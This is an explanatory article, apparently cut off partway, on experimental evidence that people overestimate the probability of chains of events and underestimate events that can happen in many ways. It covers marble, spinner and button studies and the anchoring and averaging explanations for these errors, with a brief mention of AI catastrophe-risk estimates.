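# Overestimating Conjunctive Events and Underestimating Disjunctive Events: The Evidence and Its Bearing on AI Risk Estimates

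## How the chance of a compound event is worked out

Many events whose chances people want to estimate are made up of smaller events. A new product reaches the shops on time if the design, the parts and the permits all come through, and a machine breaks down if any one of its vital parts does. Since at least the late 1950s, psychologists have studied how well people judge the chances of such events when they know, or think they know, the chances of the smaller events. They have mostly found that people overestimate the chance of an event that needs everything to go one way and underestimate the chance of an event that can come about in any of several ways. These errors matter to anyone who plans a project or runs a hazardous plant. They also matter to people who estimate the chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence, since they often base their estimates on either a chain of steps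 or a list of separate ways for things to go badly.

A *compound event* is made up of single events or stages, called *component events*, and can be conjunctive or disjunctive. A *conjunctive event*, or chain, happens only if all of its components happen. A traveller who changes from a bus to a train to a ferry gets home on time only if all three run on time. A *disjunctive event*, or many-route event, happens if at least one of its components happens. For example, a car has a flat tyre if any of its four tyres loses its air.

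### Multiplying along a chain

Shorten the traveller's journey to a bus and a train, and follow 100 trips. The bus runs on time on 90 of them. On 81 of those 90 trips the train runs on time as well. So the whole journey works on 81 trips out of 100, and that share is 90/100 multiplied by 81/90. Written for any two events A and B, this is the product rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The second factor is a conditional probability, the chance of B among the cases in which A happens. Each further event in the chain adds a factor equal to the chance of that event given that all the earlier ones have happened.

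Two events are *independent* if one happening does not change the chance of the other. P(B given A) then equals P(B), so the rule shortens to P(A) × P(B). Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, illustrate this with two boxes of marbles, one in which 50% of the marbles are black and one in which 80% are. A draw from one box cannot affect a draw from the other, so the chance of drawing a black marble from both is 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40.

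The product falls faster than most people expect. If the stages are independent and each has a 0.9 chance of success, the chance that all have succeeded is 0.81 after two stages, 0.66 after four, and 0.48 after seven, which is slightly less than even.

The figure of 0.48 depends on the seven stages being independent. Suppose instead that bad weather delays buses, trains and ferries alike, so that a traveller whose bus has come on time can be more confident about the later stages. Each stage still has a chance of 0.9 when considered alone, but each stage after the first has a chance of 0.97 given that all the earlier ones went well. The chance that the whole chain works is then 0.9 × 0.97⁶, or about 0.75. If the stages always succeed or fail together, the chance is 0.9. If no two stages ever fail on the same trip, each stage fails on a different tenth of all trips, and the chain works only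 0.3 of the time. The same seven component chances are therefore compatible with any answer from 0.3 to 0.9, and someone who puts a chain of linked stages at 0.75 may have made no mistake. An easy mistake is to multiply the chances that the stages have when considered alone, when the rule uses each stage's chance given that the earlier ones succeeded.

### At least one

For a many-route event the tempting shortcut is to add. If each of seven parts has a chance of 0.1 of failing during the year, adding gives 0.7 for a failure somewhere. That is too high, because it counts a year with two failures twice and a year with three failures three times. (With eleven parts the sum would pass 1, which no probability can do.)

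The clean way round is to ask for the opposite. "At least one part fails" is false in exactly one circumstance, namely when no part fails, and "no part fails" is a chain: the first part holds, and the second holds, and so on to the seventh. For independent parts this gives

P(at least one) = 1 − (chance that the first does not happen) × (chance that the second does not happen) × …

If seven independent parts each have a 0.9 chance of holding for a year, the chance that all seven hold is 0.9⁷ = 0.48, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. If the parts are not independent, each factor in the product is instead the chance that a part holds given that the earlier ones have held. When parts tend to fail together, the chance of at least one failure is below 0.52, because the failures are concentrated in fewer years.

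The same numbers serve for the journey and for the machine. With a chance of 0.9 that each stage goes right:

| Number of independent stages | All go right | At least one goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Each row adds up to 1, so someone who puts the chance of at least one failure among the seven parts at 0.30 has implicitly put the chance of no failure at 0.70. The true figures are 0.52 and 0.48. Underestimating the disjunctive event (at least one failure) by 0.22 is therefore the same error as overestimating the conjunctive event (no failures) by 0.22.

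The chance that everything holds and the chance that something fails must add up to 1, but a person's estimates of them may not. A subject who answers 0.30 to "will anything fail?" might, if asked separately, answer 0.60 to "will everything hold?", so experimenters have to test both wordings. An error of the same size in points can also be small relative to one chance and large relative to the other. If each of the seven parts has a 0.01 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.068. A judge who answers 0.01, the figure for a single part, understates that chance nearly sevenfold. The same judge overstates the chance that everything holds by only about 6% (0.99 against 0.932), which few people would notice.

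### The claim about people's judgments

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, had people choose between gambles and concluded that the probability people attach to a compound event is biased toward the probability of its components. This bias makes estimates for a chain too high, because a chain is less likely than any of its components (unless the other components are certain to follow). It makes estimates for a many-route event too low, because such an event is more likely than any of its components. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, described both errors, drawing on bets about drawing marbles from bags. They explained the errors by anchoring, the habit of starting from an available number and adjusting it too little.

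*Compound-event bias* here means judging chains of events too likely, and events that can happen in many ways too unlikely, relative to the chances of their components. For example, a builder who gives a project a 70% chance of finishing on time shows the bias if the chances they assign to each stage finishing on time, given that the earlier ones did, multiply to much less than 70%. Optimism about the project is not enough to show the bias, because the builder may be just as optimistic about the stages.

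The *conjunction fallacy* is a better-known error that is easy to confuse with this one. It means judging "A and B" more likely than A alone, or than B alone. In *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave 142 undergraduates a sketch of a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken, a former philosophy student and concerned with social justice. They asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second statement, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

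The product rule shows why the conjunction fallacy is an error. P(B given A) is at most 1, so P(A) multiplied by it is at most P(A), whether or not the events are independent. For seven stages at 0.9 each, then, any answer above 0.9 commits the fallacy. An answer of 0.80 does not, but if the stages are independent, it is about two thirds higher than the true value of 0.48. In that case, any answer between 0.48 and 0.9 shows the compound-event bias without the conjunction fallacy. This range widens with the number of stages, and at twenty stages it runs from 0.12 to 0.9.

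Tversky and Kahneman distinguished the conjunction fallacy from the overestimation found in earlier studies, where people's figure for "A and B" exceeds P(B) × P(A given B). Anyone who commits the fallacy also overestimates in this sense, but most ways of overestimating do not amount to the fallacy. People may therefore overestimate conjunctions even in an experiment that finds few fallacies. A high rate of fallacies on problems like Linda's also doesn't show how far off people are when they estimate the chance of a seven-stage plan. Tversky and Kahneman said that they had built their problems to elicit the fallacy, and that the results were not an unbiased measure of how common it is.

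The conjunction fallacy has a counterpart for disjunctive events. "A or B" must be at least as likely as A and as B. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that violations of this rule were very common and did not come from people reading "A or B" as "A or B, but not both". As with conjunctions, people can also be biased without breaking the rule. If seven independent parts each have a 0.1 chance of failing, an estimate of 0.30 for at least one failure follows the rule but is still much too low.

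### Two standards of error

Whether an estimate is too high depends on what it is compared with. Nilsson and colleagues, following the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, distinguish two standards. Under *correspondence*, an estimate is accurate if it agrees with the facts, which for a probability means the true chance. Under *coherence*, it is accurate if it and the judge's other estimates together obey the laws of probability.

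Correspondence can be measured only when the true chance is known, as when the experimenter has counted the marbles in a box. Nilsson and colleagues measured accuracy both by the average gap between estimated and true chances and by the correlation between them, which reflects how well people rank chains by likelihood. Someone who added 0.2 to the true chance of every chain would rank them perfectly but overestimate every one.

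People's probability estimates can be tested for coherence even when the true probabilities are unknown. The conjunction rule is one such test. A more demanding one is to multiply a person's estimates for the components and compare the product with their estimate for the whole. In 1976 the psychologist Robert Wyer asked people how probable it was that somebody had one attribute, another attribute, and both. As Nilsson and colleagues recount, the estimates for "both" closely tracked the product of the two single estimates but were systematically higher. That fits the compound-event bias, but the product is of unconditional probabilities, and a person who believes that the attributes tend to go together should give a higher figure. To show that the person's estimates are incoherent, the experimenter must also ask for the probability of one attribute given the other.

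Estimates can be coherent and still be wrong. Tversky and Kahneman described someone who thinks that tails grows more likely with every head in a row. That person's probabilities for the whole game can be perfectly consistent with one another, but they contradict what nearly everyone, presumably including this person, believes, which is that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. An incoherent set of estimates, however, must contain at least one wrong number, because the true chances obey the laws of probability.

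Many of the events that people most want to forecast have no known proportions from which to calculate a probability, as a box of marbles does. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, a paper on how to correct inconsistent estimates, gives elections and the outbreak of war as examples of events that are essentially unique, so their probability has to rest on personal judgment. Tversky and Kahneman made the more general point that, outside random sampling, probability theory does not determine the probability of an event and only constrains how probabilities relate to one another. Seeing whether the event happens does little to show which estimate was right, since a war that breaks out is compatible with an earlier estimate of 0.1 and with one of 0.9.

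A judge can partly check his or her probability estimates by gathering all the events given, say, a 30% chance and counting how many happened. Tversky and Kahneman described this check and thought people seldom make it unprompted. The count can show that the judge's 30% estimates are usually too high, but not that a particular one was. For a one-off event, the judge can check only whether the estimate agrees with his or her other estimates.

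That check also doesn't show whether to change the stage estimates or the estimate for the whole chain. Suppose a forecaster gives each of seven stages a probability of 0.9, conditional on the earlier ones, and gives the whole chain 0.70. The forecaster could make these estimates consistent by lowering the chain's probability to 0.48, as the compound-event bias would suggest, or by raising each stage's to 0.95, since 0.95 to the seventh power is about 0.70.

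## Experiments with marbles and spinners

In experiments with bags of marbles, spinners or stated percentages, the experimenter sets the chance of each component event, shows it to the subjects, and calculates the chance of the compound event. The experimenter can then compare people's estimates with the true chance as well as with one another. Psychologists used such materials both to see which bets people prefer and to collect numerical estimates.

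### Choosing between bets

In 1969 the psychologist Paul Slovic compared gambles that looked different but had the same chance of paying off. One paid if a single event of probability p happened. The other paid only if four events all happened, each with a probability equal to the fourth root of p, so that the four probabilities multiply to p. For instance, four events at 0.7 each match a single event at 0.24. People were much more willing to play the four-event gamble than the single-event one, as Fischhoff (1985) recounts in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*.

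A gamble that requires four wins in a row, each with a probability of 0.7, presumably looks better than a single gamble with a probability of 0.24, though the overall odds are about the same. But preferring the longer gamble does not by itself show that players overestimated its odds, since a player who knew the odds were equal might have chosen it because it was more enjoyable.

The choices in Bar-Hillel's 1973 paper are harder to explain that way. She also had subjects choose between bets on a single event and bets on a series of events, and Tversky and Kahneman describe three of the bets. In the simple bet, the subject wins by drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red, a chance of 0.50. In the conjunctive bet, nine tenths of the marbles are red and the subject must draw red seven times in a row, putting the marble back each time, a chance of 0.48. In the disjunctive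 bet, a tenth of the marbles are red and the subject needs at least one red in seven draws, a chance of 0.52. Most subjects preferred the conjunctive bet to the simple one and the simple one to the disjunctive one, so in both comparisons most chose the bet they were less likely to win.

A preference for longer games cannot explain these choices, because the conjunctive and disjunctive bets both took seven draws, yet subjects sought out the conjunctive bet and avoided the disjunctive one. Indifference cannot explain them either, because subjects who were indifferent between a 0.48 and a 0.50 chance of winning would have split about evenly.

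These choices show the direction of the error but very little about its size. A subject who correctly judges the simple bet's probability to be 0.50 and prefers the chain must put the chain above 0.50, but that could mean 0.51 or 0.85. The mistake also lowered the subject's chance of winning by only about two percentage points.

### Asking for a number

Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, simulated a task in which a person succeeds only by choosing correctly at every stage, like a traveller who has to pick the right transport for each leg of a journey. According to Fischhoff, when three events each had a probability of 0.5, subjects estimated the chance that all three would occur at 0.30, while the true figure is 0.125. When each event had a probability of 0.25, they estimated 0.11 instead of 0.016.

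Both answers are below the chance of a single stage, so subjects did lower their estimates for the extra stages, but not nearly enough. An answer of 0.30 would be right if each of the three events had a chance of 0.67, and 0.11 would be right if each had a chance of 0.48.

A summary figure like 0.11 can also hide very different answers from individual subjects. Cohen and colleagues mention experiments from 1958 in which many people seemed to add the chances of the stages instead of multiplying them. Adding three chances of 0.25 gives 0.75. If 0.11 is a mean, it could result from one subject in eight adding and the rest multiplying correctly.

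Subjects in this kind of task may also not believe the chances they are given. In earlier studies where people looked for a hidden target in a grid of cells, the same researchers had found that people do not treat the cells as equally likely, but try to guess where the experimenter has put the target. A subject who trusts such guesses may rate his chance of choosing correctly between two options at more than 0.5. His estimate of 0.30 for three stages could then come from correctly multiplying chances that were too high. Spinners and marbles leave less room for this, because nobody has hidden anything, but the estimates were much the same. Fischhoff cites an estimate of 0.15 from Bar-Hillel's study for three events at 0.25, which is a little worse than 0.11.

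### Three spinners

Fischhoff had a practical reason for running the most detailed of these studies. Many risks that officials must explain to the public arise only if several things go wrong together. For example, a landfill has to leak, a person has to drink the water, and the chemicals have to make that person ill. A survey sponsored by the US Environmental Protection Agency had represented such a risk with two spinners, one for exposure and one for death given exposure, and laypeople in discussion groups had liked the format. Spinners are also used in children's games, and decision analysts use them to elicit probability estimates from clients. If people could not combine three spinners, they would be unlikely to do better with less clearly defined events.

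His subjects saw three circles, each with a black sector and an arrow, and estimated the chance that all three arrows would stop in the black. Each subject judged twelve sets of circles. The true chance was 0.125 in four sets, 0.016 in another four, and 0.002 in the last four. Within each group of four, he varied the chances of the individual spinners. In one of the 0.002 sets, each spinner had a 0.125 chance of stopping in the black, and in another the chances were 0.016, 0.21 and 0.595. The smallest sector always came first. The instructions explained how to write small chances, for example that 0.006 means 6 times in 1,000 spins.

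He gave this task to 210 people in four versions:

- The basic version showed the spinners and asked for the chance.
- The lottery version asked subjects to imagine winning $100 if all three arrows stopped in the black, and to say how much they would pay to play.
- In the sequential lottery, the game moved on to the next spinner only if the previous arrow had stopped in the black.
- The numerical version dropped the spinners and simply stated three percentages.

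A year later he gave 115 people a fifth version, in which the three spinners stood for a landfill leak, a person's exposure to the chemicals, and illness from that exposure. All the subjects answered advertisements in the University of Oregon student newspaper. Judging by earlier groups recruited the same way, about two thirds were students, and nearly all had some university education.

The simplest check on the answers is the conjunction rule, under which a chain cannot be more likely than its least likely component. With spinners, he let an answer exceed the smallest sector by up to 0.02, in case the subject had misjudged its size. Only 47 of the 210 subjects (22.3%) followed the rule on all twelve sets, and 26 broke it on all twelve. He called subjects "coherent" if they broke the rule at most twice and "noncoherent" if they broke it ten times or more.

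| Version | Subjects | Coherent | Noncoherent | Mean answer when the true chance was 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic spinners | 62 | 55% | 13% | 0.060 |
| Lottery | 53 | 36% | 38% | 0.086 |
| Sequential lottery | 59 | 44% | 20% | 0.064 |
| Numbers only | 36 | 44% | 44% | 0.114 |
| Hazardous waste | 115 | 50% | 23% | 0.077 |

The conjunction fallacy is judging a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts. The questions about three spinners included no character sketch like Linda's, yet more than three quarters of the subjects committed the fallacy at least once. Fischhoff had not designed the questions to provoke it, and he wrote that the rate came as quite a surprise.

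### What changed the answers and what did not

Of the four original versions, the one with basic spinners had the most subjects who kept to the rule. The size of the estimates did not vary consistently across versions. The imaginary $100 did not make subjects think they were more likely to win, so the overestimates do not look like wishful thinking. In a second test for wishful thinking, half of the hazardous-waste forms described a risk to the reader and half a risk to someone else. The average answers on the two forms differed by at most 0.02. The stakes were imaginary in both tests, and Fischhoff suggested repeating them with real ones.

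Most subjects either kept to the rule nearly always or broke it nearly always. This was most marked in the numerical version, where 16 of the 36 subjects were coherent, 16 were noncoherent, and only 4 fell in between. The averages for everyone together therefore describe few actual people. Pooled over the four original versions, they look like this:

| True chance | All subjects | Coherent | Noncoherent |
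|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.322 | 0.149 | 0.528 |
| 0.016 | 0.135 | 0.039 | 0.303 |
| 0.002 | 0.077 | 0.015 | 0.194 |

Coherent subjects overestimated the most likely chains by about a fifth and the least likely ones more than sevenfold. Noncoherent subjects overestimated the least likely ones nearly a hundredfold. Part of this gap comes from how the groups were defined, since people who give high answers will break the coherence rule more often.

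Some of the coherent group's error also appears when people judge a single spinner. After the twelve sets, subjects in the three groups that had seen spinners judged twelve single spinners, including ones with black sectors covering 0.125, 0.016 and 0.002 of the circle. The three groups' average answers were 0.115 to 0.128, 0.021 to 0.031, and 0.007 to 0.010, respectively. People were accurate about the 0.125 sector but put the smallest at four or five times its size. So when coherent subjects gave 0.015 for a chain with a chance of 0.002, most of the excess (measured as a ratio) came from the difficulty of judging a very small chance, and combining the three spinners at most doubled the answer. For a chance of 0.016, combining them raised the answers by between a quarter and nine tenths.

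The answers for single spinners also rule out poor eyesight as an explanation for the other results, because coherent and noncoherent subjects judged one spinner at a time similarly and differed only when they had to combine three.

Coherent subjects' estimates depended on how a chain's probability was split among the spinners, although they should not have. These subjects gave chains with three equal spinners about twice the chance that they gave the most uneven sets. For chains with a true chance of 0.002, their average estimates were 0.022 for the equal spinners and 0.008 for the set that began with a sector of 0.016. They were evidently paying attention to the smallest sector, which is sensible because the chance of the whole chain cannot exceed it. The effect did not appear in the numerical version, among noncoherent subjects, or with hazardous waste.

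He also asked forty-three people from the hazardous-waste groups to write down unrelated events to which they would give certain chances, such as an international event at 75%, a personal event at 10% and a change in the weather at 5%. They then judged the chance that three of these events would all happen. For three chains with true chances of 0.131, 0.013 and 0.002, their mean answers were 0.320, 0.177 and 0.128. The last answer is about seventy times too high, and it is higher than the chance of either of the two least likely events in the chain. Only a third of the subjects followed the conjunction rule on all four questions.

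This version matters because few people have ever needed to know whether three arrows will all stop in the black, but everyone has had to think about the weather and the news. Subjects did no better with events from their own lives. Those who broke the rule had also tended to break it on the hazardous-waste questions (the correlation was 0.58), so following the rule seems to depend more on the person than on the topic. Across all groups, women made up 72% of the noncoherent subjects and 49% of the coherent ones. Fischhoff thought a plausible reason was how much mathematics and science people had studied.

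### Drawing a chance instead of stating one

A person might understand how unlikely a chain of events is but be unable to express it as a decimal. To test this, Fischhoff gave another group sets of three blank circles and asked them to colour in black sectors so that a player would have a stated chance of winning, from 25% down to 0.2%. Three equal sectors give a 25% chance if each covers 63% of its circle. Subjects coloured in about 38%. The average sectors multiply to a chance of about 0.056, so a player who was meant to win one time in four would win about one time in eighteen.

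The errors were larger for smaller targets. To create a 0.2% chance of winning, subjects should have coloured about an eighth of each circle, but they coloured about 3%. The size of the resulting error depends on the method of averaging. The typical chance of winning was too low by a factor of 7 using the average of the chances that individual subjects created, 74 using the product of the average sectors, and 2,000 using the geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few extreme subjects. By every measure, and for every target, subjects made winning much less likely than they meant to.

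In both tasks, subjects overestimated the chance that three moderately likely events would all happen. Those who judged three spinners at 0.5 each gave them a joint chance of 0.34, and those who wanted a joint chance of 0.25 drew spinners at a little under 0.4 each. When asked for a second set of lotteries with the same chances but a more attractive look, subjects made the first spinner's sector the largest, apparently because they believed other people judge by the spinner they see first.

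The amounts subjects offered to pay are another check that does not need decimals. In the sequential lottery, subjects offered around a dollar to play for $100 on a chain with a 0.002 chance of winning, which is worth 20 cents on average. When they later saw the same chance as a single spinner, they offered 12 cents. For a chance of 0.125, they offered between $4 and $8 for the chains and $2.40 for the single spinner. This resembles Slovic's result, with prices in place of preferences. The comparison isn't perfect, because subjects saw the single spinners alongside others with chances as high as 0.84, and a sector of 0.002 may have looked especially hopeless beside those.

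Fischhoff advised finding a way to show the public a rare event's small chance directly, rather than explaining the event as a combination of likelier ones. Someone who sees the separate risks of exposure and illness, and then the official figure for both together, will probably be surprised by how small that figure is. Fischhoff could not say whether that person would then learn something about chains of events or stop trusting one of the numbers.

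### At least one of twelve

The study also tested disjunctive events. After judging the twelve spinners one at a time, the subjects estimated the chance that at least one arrow would stop in the black if all twelve were spun. Their average answer was 0.67, but their estimates for the single spinners imply 0.996. That leaves a 0.33 chance that all twelve arrows would miss, where their own estimates imply 0.004. The average of 0.67 is even lower than the roughly 0.80 they had given the most likely spinner alone, so some subjects must have broken the rule that "A or B" is at least as likely as A.

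They were much better at judging the number of hits. They expected about four, and their estimates for the twelve spinners add up to 3.6.

He had asked the same two questions about the twelve sets of three, where a hit means that all three arrows of a set stop in the black. These answers are harder to interpret because two errors roughly cancelled out. The true chance of at least one hit is 0.455, and the average answers in the four versions ran from 0.35 to 0.54. But the subjects had overestimated the chance of a hit in each set, and those estimates imply a chance of 0.72 to 0.84 for at least one hit. They were therefore again underestimating a disjunctive event relative to its components. Their answers correspond well with the facts but are not coherent with their own estimates for each set.

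The average subject also expected more than three hits, although the true expectation is 0.57. Someone who expects three hits from twelve independent sets should be about 97% sure of getting at least one, but subjects put the chance at about 50%.

### A later test with marbles and buttons

Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, returned to the disjunctive half of Bar-Hillel's experiment. They preregistered the study, recording their plan before they collected the data. They recruited American adults online instead of school-age students, asked them to imagine the marbles instead of handling them, and used different numbers. One bet allowed twenty draws from a jar with one red marble among twenty, putting the marble back each time, and paid if red came up at least once, which has a probability of 0.64. The other allowed a single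 draw from a jar in which 12, 13 or 14 of the twenty marbles were red, depending on the group.

Of 300 participants, 217 chose the single draw. It was the worse bet only in the group with 12 red marbles, where its chance was 0.60, and 74 of the 100 people in that group chose it. In the other two groups, where its chance was 0.65 and 0.70, it was the better bet. The share who chose it was nearly the same in all three groups, at 74%, 71% and 72%. That makes sense if most participants put the chance for the twenty draws far below 0.60, so that one more or one fewer red marble didn't change their choice.

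Direct estimates confirm this. New groups estimated the chance of drawing at least one red marble, and their average answers were 42% for twenty draws from a jar of twenty, 38% for a hundred draws from a hundred, and 38% for three hundred from three hundred. The right answer is about 63% or 64% in each case. These participants also had some help. Many people in a pilot had answered either 100% or the chance of getting red on a single draw, so Yousif and Keil told participants that neither was correct.

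Another group had to divide 100% among drawing no red marble, exactly one, and two or more. They gave 61.5% to no red marble, but the true probability is 36%. Drawing no red marble means drawing blue twenty times in a row, so this group also overestimated a conjunctive event. This is the closest the study came to testing the conjunctive half of the 1973 experiment. There appears to be no preregistered replication of the conjunctive bets themselves.

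Yousif and Keil then tested the same probabilities in a different scenario. Participants imagined choosing between 100 presses of a button with a 1 in 100 chance of giving a prize and a single press of a button with a better chance. When the single press had a 65% chance, 71 of 100 people chose the hundred presses, which have only a 63% chance of giving at least one prize. When it had a 70% or 75% chance, about half still did. Direct estimates for the hundred presses were 19 to 31 percentage points higher than for the equivalent jar and did not differ reliably from the true figure. When participants divided the probability among the possible outcomes, they gave 25% to getting no prize. The true figure is 37%, so they underestimated the chance of failing every time, which other participants had overestimated with marbles.

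None of Fischhoff's changes to his spinners had an effect like this. The underestimate of disjunctive events persisted when the numbers changed, when people estimated instead of betting, and when adults were tested instead of children, but it disappeared when button presses replaced the marbles. Yousif and Keil think that people feel a link between successive presses, so that a prize must come sooner or later, whereas putting a marble back makes each draw look like a fresh start. They grant that other explanations are possible, including a difference in how much control people feel they have. They did not offer a chain bet with buttons, so their results don't show whether the overestimate of conjunctive events also depends on the story.

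### Why rare chains bring the largest errors

Three of the studies asked for the chance of three events with equal component chances, and their results line up well:

| Chance of each of three events | True chance of all three | Cohen and colleagues | Bar-Hillel | Fischhoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.30 | | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.125 | 0.002 | | | 0.08 |

In every cell, people's answer is about 0.4 to 0.7 times the chance of a single event. When the chance of a single event halves, their answers fall to roughly a half or a third of what they were, while the true chance of the chain falls to an eighth. So the ratio of the answer to the true chance is larger for rarer chains. Fischhoff put the overestimate at a factor of two for middling chances and 10 to 100 for very small ones.

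The pattern reverses when the error is measured in percentage points. His subjects overestimated by about 21 points for the three spinners at 0.5 and by about 8 points for those at 0.125. The participants who divided up the outcomes of twenty draws overestimated a chain with a true chance of 36% by 26 points, a factor of only 1.7. Which measure matters depends on the decision. A planner choosing between two projects that might well succeed will care about an error of 26 points, while a regulator judging whether to expect an accident once in 500 years or once in 13 will care about the ratio.

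The factor of 10 to 100 does not carry over to the chains in ordinary planning. Most of the spinners had chances of a half or less, while each stage of a serious plan is usually likely to succeed, closer to drawing red from the bag with nine red marbles in ten. Nobody can overestimate a 30% chance of success by more than a factor of about 3.3, because no probability exceeds 1. The spinner chains also had only three stages, while the bets in the 1973 example had seven. The subjects were mostly students or schoolchildren, and the experimenters gave them events that did not affect one another, so multiplying the stated chances was always right. The stages of a real plan are often linked, and then multiplying their separate chances gives the wrong answer.

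## Four explanations of the error and how they were tested

When people estimate the chance that three equally likely events will all happen, their answer is usually somewhat below the chance of a single event but far above the true chance. Psychologists have proposed four main explanations. People may start from the chance of one event and adjust it too little, or they may average the chances of the events. They may reason correctly from memories that they sometimes misread. Or they may take the chance of one event and shift it up or down almost at random.

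Two cases show how the explanations differ. One is a pair of independent events with chances of 0.5 and 0.8, where the chance of both is 0.40 and the chance of at least one is 0.90. The other is a chain of seven independent stages, each with a 0.9 chance of success, where the chance that all seven succeed is 0.48.

### Starting from one stage and stopping early

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was anchoring and adjustment. Someone who judges the seven-stage chain has one number at hand, 0.9. The person sees that the whole chain must be less likely than that and lowers the number, but not by enough. For a many-route event, the person starts from the low chance of a single component and raises it too little. One simple way to write this down is

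estimate = c + k × (true chance − c)

where c is the chance of the component the person starts from, and k is the share of the distance that the person covers, between 0 and 1. With k at 0.5, the estimate for the seven-stage chain is 0.69. For seven parts that each have a 0.1 chance of failing, the estimate for at least one failure is 0.31, when the true chance is 0.52. The error grows with the number of stages, because the true chance moves further from the starting point and the person still covers only half the distance. At twenty stages the estimate is 0.51 and the true chance is 0.12.

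This fits the evidence from marbles and spinners well. Anyone who covers less than 95% of the distance will prefer the seven-draw marble bet at 0.48 to the simple bet at 0.50, and the average answers for Fischhoff's three equal spinners covered roughly 40% to 50% of it. But the formula uses the true chance, which the person doesn't know, so a full account has to explain how people know which way to move and when to stop.

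Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich proposed an explanation in 2001, which Röseler, Incerti and colleagues describe and test in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025). Under this explanation, a person asks whether the starting number, or anchor, is plausible. If it isn't, the person shifts it and asks again, stopping at the first number that seems plausible. Plausible numbers form a range around the right one, so the person stops at the edge nearest the anchor. Röseler and colleagues wrote this as a formula in which the estimate moves away from the anchor in equal jumps, with a pause between jumps. People with less time should then make fewer jumps and finish closer to the anchor.

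Four preregistered studies with 898 people in all tested this. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below some figure, which was either half or twice the true length. High hints raised the estimates by about 1,570 km on average. A two-minute limit for the whole task halved the typical time people took, but the effect of the hint was about the same with the limit (1,629 km) as without it (1,507 km). In another study, 368 people answered well-known anchoring questions, such as the height of the tallest redwood, and the anchoring effects were again large and did not depend on time. In the other two, people marked distances between cities on a line or chose between two counts of letters on a screen. Answers did not move toward the anchors in either study, and on the line people overshot the true distance in the direction away from the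 anchor.

Röseler and colleagues conclude that psychologists should discard the current version of the adjustment model, though they still consider this family of models the most promising. Their result bears on one part of Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, the idea that people adjust from the anchor toward the answer in one direction and stop short because they run out of time or effort. It does not contradict the observation that answers stay close to a number people have just considered, which two of the four studies confirmed. The test could also have missed the effect if people finish adjusting within a second or two, or if they adjust faster instead of stopping sooner.

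The studies also differ from judgments of compound events because the experimenters supplied the anchors and asked about single quantities. In a chain, the number a person starts from helps determine the answer, so staying near it is less odd than staying near an arbitrary figure for the length of a river. A direct test would ask people to estimate the chance of a chain with and without a time limit.

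### Averaging the components

On another account, people combine all the component chances but use the wrong operation. Nilsson, Winman and colleagues (2009), in *Linda is not a bearded lady*, proposed that people take a *configural weighted average*, in which the weight on a component depends on whether it is the lower or the higher one. For a chain of two events the rule is

estimate for "A and B" = β × (lower chance) + (1 − β) × (higher chance)

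where the weight β lies between 0.5 and 1. Nilsson and his co-authors usually set it at about 0.8. Chances of 0.5 and 0.8 then give 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56, where the product is 0.40. For a many-route event the heavier weight goes to the higher chance. If that weight is also 0.8, the estimate for at least one of the two events is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74, where the true chance is 0.90.

An average of two unequal numbers lies between them, so 0.56 is higher than the chance of the less likely event and 0.74 is lower than the chance of the more likely one. Someone who averages therefore commits the conjunction fallacy, and the matching error for disjunctions, whenever the two chances differ. Under anchoring, a person can commit the fallacy only by starting from the more likely component, because lowering the less likely one gives an estimate below both.

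The averaging formula covers two components, but any weighted average of seven or twenty 0.9s is also 0.9, so people who average would not lower their estimate at all as equal stages are added. Not everyone can be averaging, because Fischhoff's subjects put the chance of all three spinners succeeding, at 0.5 each, at 0.34 on average. But some of them could have been. If 57% of subjects averaged and 43% multiplied correctly, their mean answer would be 0.34. It would also be 0.34 if every subject had started from 0.5 and covered 43% of the distance to the correct answer of 0.125, so we can't tell from the group average which happened.

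People may average probabilities when they should multiply them because they tend to add up pieces of information that they consider one after another with limited capacity. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) cite a large body of work that found this tendency. Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) agree with Tversky and Kahneman that people respond to similarity and to how easily things come to mind, but attribute the biases mainly to this habit of adding. A person can average two chances without multiplying in the usual sense, by taking a large chunk of the smaller chance and adding a small chunk of the larger.

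The habit of averaging may also do little harm in some settings. Sundh and Denrell, in *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates*, note that when people know the component chances only roughly, the weighted average correlates better with the true joint chance than the product does. Suppose one event has a chance of 0.1 or 0.2 and another has a chance of 0.8 or 0.9. The four possible chains have true chances of 0.08, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.18, and the weighted average gives 0.24, 0.26, 0.32 and 0.34. These estimates are two to three times too high, but they are in the right order. Someone relying on them would choose well among several plans with the same number of steps, but could go badly wrong in deciding whether any of the plans is worth starting.

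### Learning the chances, and seeing one's own estimates

If people overestimate chains because they misjudge the components, better knowledge of the components should reduce the error. Nilsson and colleagues tested this in their 2013 experiments, where people had to learn the chances by watching marbles come out of boxes on a computer screen.

In the first experiment, 29 students at the University of Basel, most of whom had taken a statistics course, watched 40 draws from each of five boxes and then estimated the chances of single draws and of pairs of draws from two boxes. They then repeated the procedure. They could earn a bonus for accuracy.

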